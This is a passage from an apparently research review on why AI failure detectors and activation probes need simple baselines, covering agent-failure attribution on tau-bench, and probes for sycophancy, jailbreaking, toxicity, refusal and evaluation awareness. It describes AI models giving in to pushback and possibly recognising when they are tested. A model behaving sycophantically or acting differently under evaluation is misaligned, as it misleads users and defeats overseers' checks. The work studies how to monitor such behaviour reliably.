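which gives a $q$ of about 66%, almost exactly the benchmark's share. The activation probe likewise ranks first only if more than 63% of the errors are injected. Agents in ordinary use make natural mistakes, so a developer should care most about the scores on natural failures. The type of task may explain part of the gap, since every coding failure in the test set is injected.

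On Aegis, a rule that labels every agent in the conversation as faulty gets a micro-F1 of 49.2%, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%, because finding most of the faulty agents can offset many false positives in an F1 score. The gap is much larger when only an exactly correct list of agents counts, with GPT-4.1 scoring 20.7% and the rule 1.5%.

### When the label follows a convention

Injected errors have a known location, but for natural failures someone has to decide which step was to blame, and there may not be one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies this problem on tau-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The researchers replayed failed runs and looked for the "decisive step", the first change to the database after which the correct actions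 could no longer produce that state.

Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a single step that made the failure unavoidable. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while it could still have reached the goal. For those failures, the label by convention marks the point where the agent gave up. This is usually the end of the run, so a rule that always names the last step does very well. The table compares the rule's accuracy, in per cent, with that of the tested methods that read the run or the agent's activations.

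| Agent and domain | Always the last step | Tested method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, retail | 96 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, airline | 88 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, airline | 67 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, airline | 15 | 32 |

The last row differs because the Qwen agent more often failed by making a harmful change to the database.

A judge can lose points here for a reasonable answer. GPT-4o tended to name an early root cause instead of the moment when the agent gave up. Another judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, scored 41% on the smaller Llama agent's airline runs and 5% on those of the larger one. When Naagarajan and Streif told it about the convention, it scored 85% and 31%. Most of its errors had come from using a different definition of "decisive".

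Naagarajan and Streif report that the last-step rule falls to near chance on failures with a verified decisive step. One of their smaller samples doesn't fit this well. Of the 34 airline failures in the second row, 12 had a verified step, but the rule was right on about 30, so it must have been right on at least eight of the 12. The rule's accuracy also doesn't rise steadily across agents as verified steps become rarer, although the paper describes the two as moving together. The convention clearly affects the rule's accuracy, but so does the position of the verified steps.

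The share of verifiable failures also varies a great deal between benchmarks. It was 87.4% for a GPT-4.1 agent on the telecom part of tau²-bench, a successor to tau-bench. Naagarajan and Streif recommend that every benchmark report this share, and they describe a correction that needs only the labelled steps and the length of each run:

1. Score three rules that always name the first, middle or last step.
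2. Choose the best rule on a random half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half. Repeat this over many random splits.
3. Subtract the best rule's accuracy from the judge's. The difference is the **positional lift**, $L=\mathrm{Acc}(f)-A_{\mathrm{pos}}$, which needs an interval like any other estimate.
4. Correct for the number of judges and datasets compared.

Judges can still show real skill after the correction. Six of 30 comparisons passed, all for judges that look for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, where a step's position reveals little about the answer. Some published systems also clearly beat a simple baseline on agent runs. On one part of the Who&When benchmark, the best reported accuracy is 51.6%, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step.

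Monitors that detect whether a run failed also need a baseline. On tau-bench, counting the steps gave an AUC of 0.716, and a detector based on the agent's activations gave 0.787. A detector that compared the run's text with the text of successful runs did much worse, at 0.551, but its performance depended heavily on which model played the customer. In a controlled comparison, its AUC was 0.805 with GPT-4o as the customer and 0.547 with a local open model, while the activation detector's AUC changed only from 0.781 to 0.810. A text baseline that does poorly on one set of simulated conversations may therefore do well on another.

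### Text baselines for activation probes

An activation probe can succeed by picking up the words in the text the model was processing. A classifier trained on the words alone shows how much of the probe's score this could explain.

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) ran this comparison for sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user who pushes back. In their conversations, a user states a falsehood or a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user replies with a stock phrase such as "That's plain wrong." GPT-5 labelled whether the assistant's next reply gave in. The researchers trained activation probes on the end of the conversation and, as a control, a TF-IDF classifier on the replies. The table gives the AUCs.

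| Model | Subject | Activation probe | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | facts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | opinions | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The word classifier comes within 0.01 to 0.08 of the activation probe because Gemma words its replies differently when it gives in. In the printed examples, it writes "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" when it gives in and "Okay, I understand you disagree." when it doesn't. The researchers had cut each reply down to the part that states the assistant's position, which removed irrelevant text but left the most telling words.

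Baez and colleagues also trained probes on one subject and tested them on the other. For Llama, the probe trained on facts fell from 0.91 to 0.61 when tested on opinions, which they take as a sign that the model represents the two kinds of sycophancy differently. The text control covers only training and testing on the same subject. If the word classifier also fell sharply on the other subject, differences in wording between the subjects could explain much of the result.

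Word patterns are much more useful for detecting some behaviours than others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained activation probes on Qwen2.5-7B and transferred them to other models without labels from those models. They compared the transferred probes with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the labelled text. The last two columns give AUCs on test sets in which positive and negative examples have similar vocabularies.

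| Target | TF-IDF | Original probe | Transferred to Qwen2.5-3B | TF-IDF, similar words | Transferred probe, similar words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.904 | 0.976 | 0.951 | 0.706 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.828 | 0.778 |
| Sentiment | 0.845 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.831 | 0.969 |

On jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules), the word classifier scored slightly higher than even the original probe. It came fairly close on toxicity but was well behind on sentiment, presumably because phrases such as "not bad" mean something different from their separate words.

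Lee and Kondor also removed every test example that contained any of the word classifier's 50 most predictive words. This left no positive examples for jailbreaking. On toxicity, the word classifier fell to 0.751, while the transferred probe scored 0.969. This comparison favours the probe, since the removed words were the ones the word classifier relied on most. The probe's results on the sets with similar words are more informative. Its score fell by about 0.16 on jailbreaking and 0.10 on toxicity but did not fall on sentiment, which suggests that the jailbreaking and toxicity probes also relied on vocabulary.

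Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, builds the comparison into the score. The study asks whether a model's activations show, before it writes anything, that it is about to refuse a question or make up an answer. The question itself offers clues. In the Qwen3-1.7B data, for example, all 147 refusals concern events after a cutoff date, and nearly all questions about such events name a year. Kazei therefore counts only the probe's margin over the best of four baselines:

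$$h_{\text{adds}}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{probe}}-\max_j \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{baseline }j}$$

One baseline uses TF-IDF on the question. The others use simple features such as its length, then add its subject and expected difficulty. The probe beat the best baseline at telling refusals from made-up answers by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. Its 2.2-point lead on Llama 3.2 3B was too small to distinguish from noise. At predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the probe led by at most about three points. Choosing the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines also tends to produce a small lead by chance, so Kazei gives little weight to differences of a point or two.

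### Two readings of a strong baseline

A text classifier can match a more elaborate tool for two reasons, and its score doesn't show which one applies. The dataset may be confounded, meaning that the examples of the behaviour happen to be worded differently for some other reason. Or the behaviour may really be visible in the text. If a model always writes that the user is right when it gives in, counting words detects this well and an activation probe is unnecessary.

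Removing the telltale words as a test can give results that are hard to interpret. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUC of probes for malicious requests fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after such a removal. If the probes had only lost their evidence, the AUC should have fallen to about 0.5. Below 0.10, they ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, so the editing probably left or created a cue that pointed in the opposite direction. Removal can also destroy the behaviour itself. A sycophantic reply may no longer be sycophantic without the words that express agreement, so someone has to check the labels again after editing.

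A better test applies both classifiers, without retraining, to naturally occurring examples from a different source with independent labels. The source should resemble the setting where the tool will run. Pairs of examples that share their vocabulary but differ in the behaviour also help, because they show whether the activation probe can detect anything that the word classifier can't.

| Result on the new examples | Likely explanation | What to do |
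|---|---|---|
| The text classifier still does well | the behaviour is visible in the wording | use the cheap detector |
| The text classifier fails and the activation probe does well | the original data were confounded, but the probe learned more than their wording | use the probe, and report its margin on the new data |
| Both fail | both learned cues specific to the original data | repair the data and retrain |

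*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) is close to the second case. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the study's synthetic conversations did significantly worse than an activation probe on the evaluation datasets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports more mixed results for harmful requests. Activation probes clearly beat word matching on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but they lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

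Formatting can also be a confounding cue. Some researchers have used activation probes to argue that models can tell when they are being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* partly separates a prompt's purpose from its format and finds that the probes mostly respond to the structured layout typical of benchmarks. A TF-IDF baseline can miss layout, so a control should also include features such as length, position and formatting.

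Xu and Gao leave both explanations open for ALFAgent. The faulty step may state its mistake so plainly that a careful reader could spot it without the other steps, or its wording may carry traces of the injected instruction. In their work on AFTraj, they used 468 failures on agent tasks to compare a word classifier with one that saw only features such as a turn's position and length. The word classifier scored higher on injected errors (64.2% against 44.6%) but not on natural failures (58.1% against 63.1%). This makes traces of the injection more likely, although planted errors may also be more blatant. A more direct check would be to train the ALFAgent classifier on injected errors and test it on the same agent's natural mistakes.
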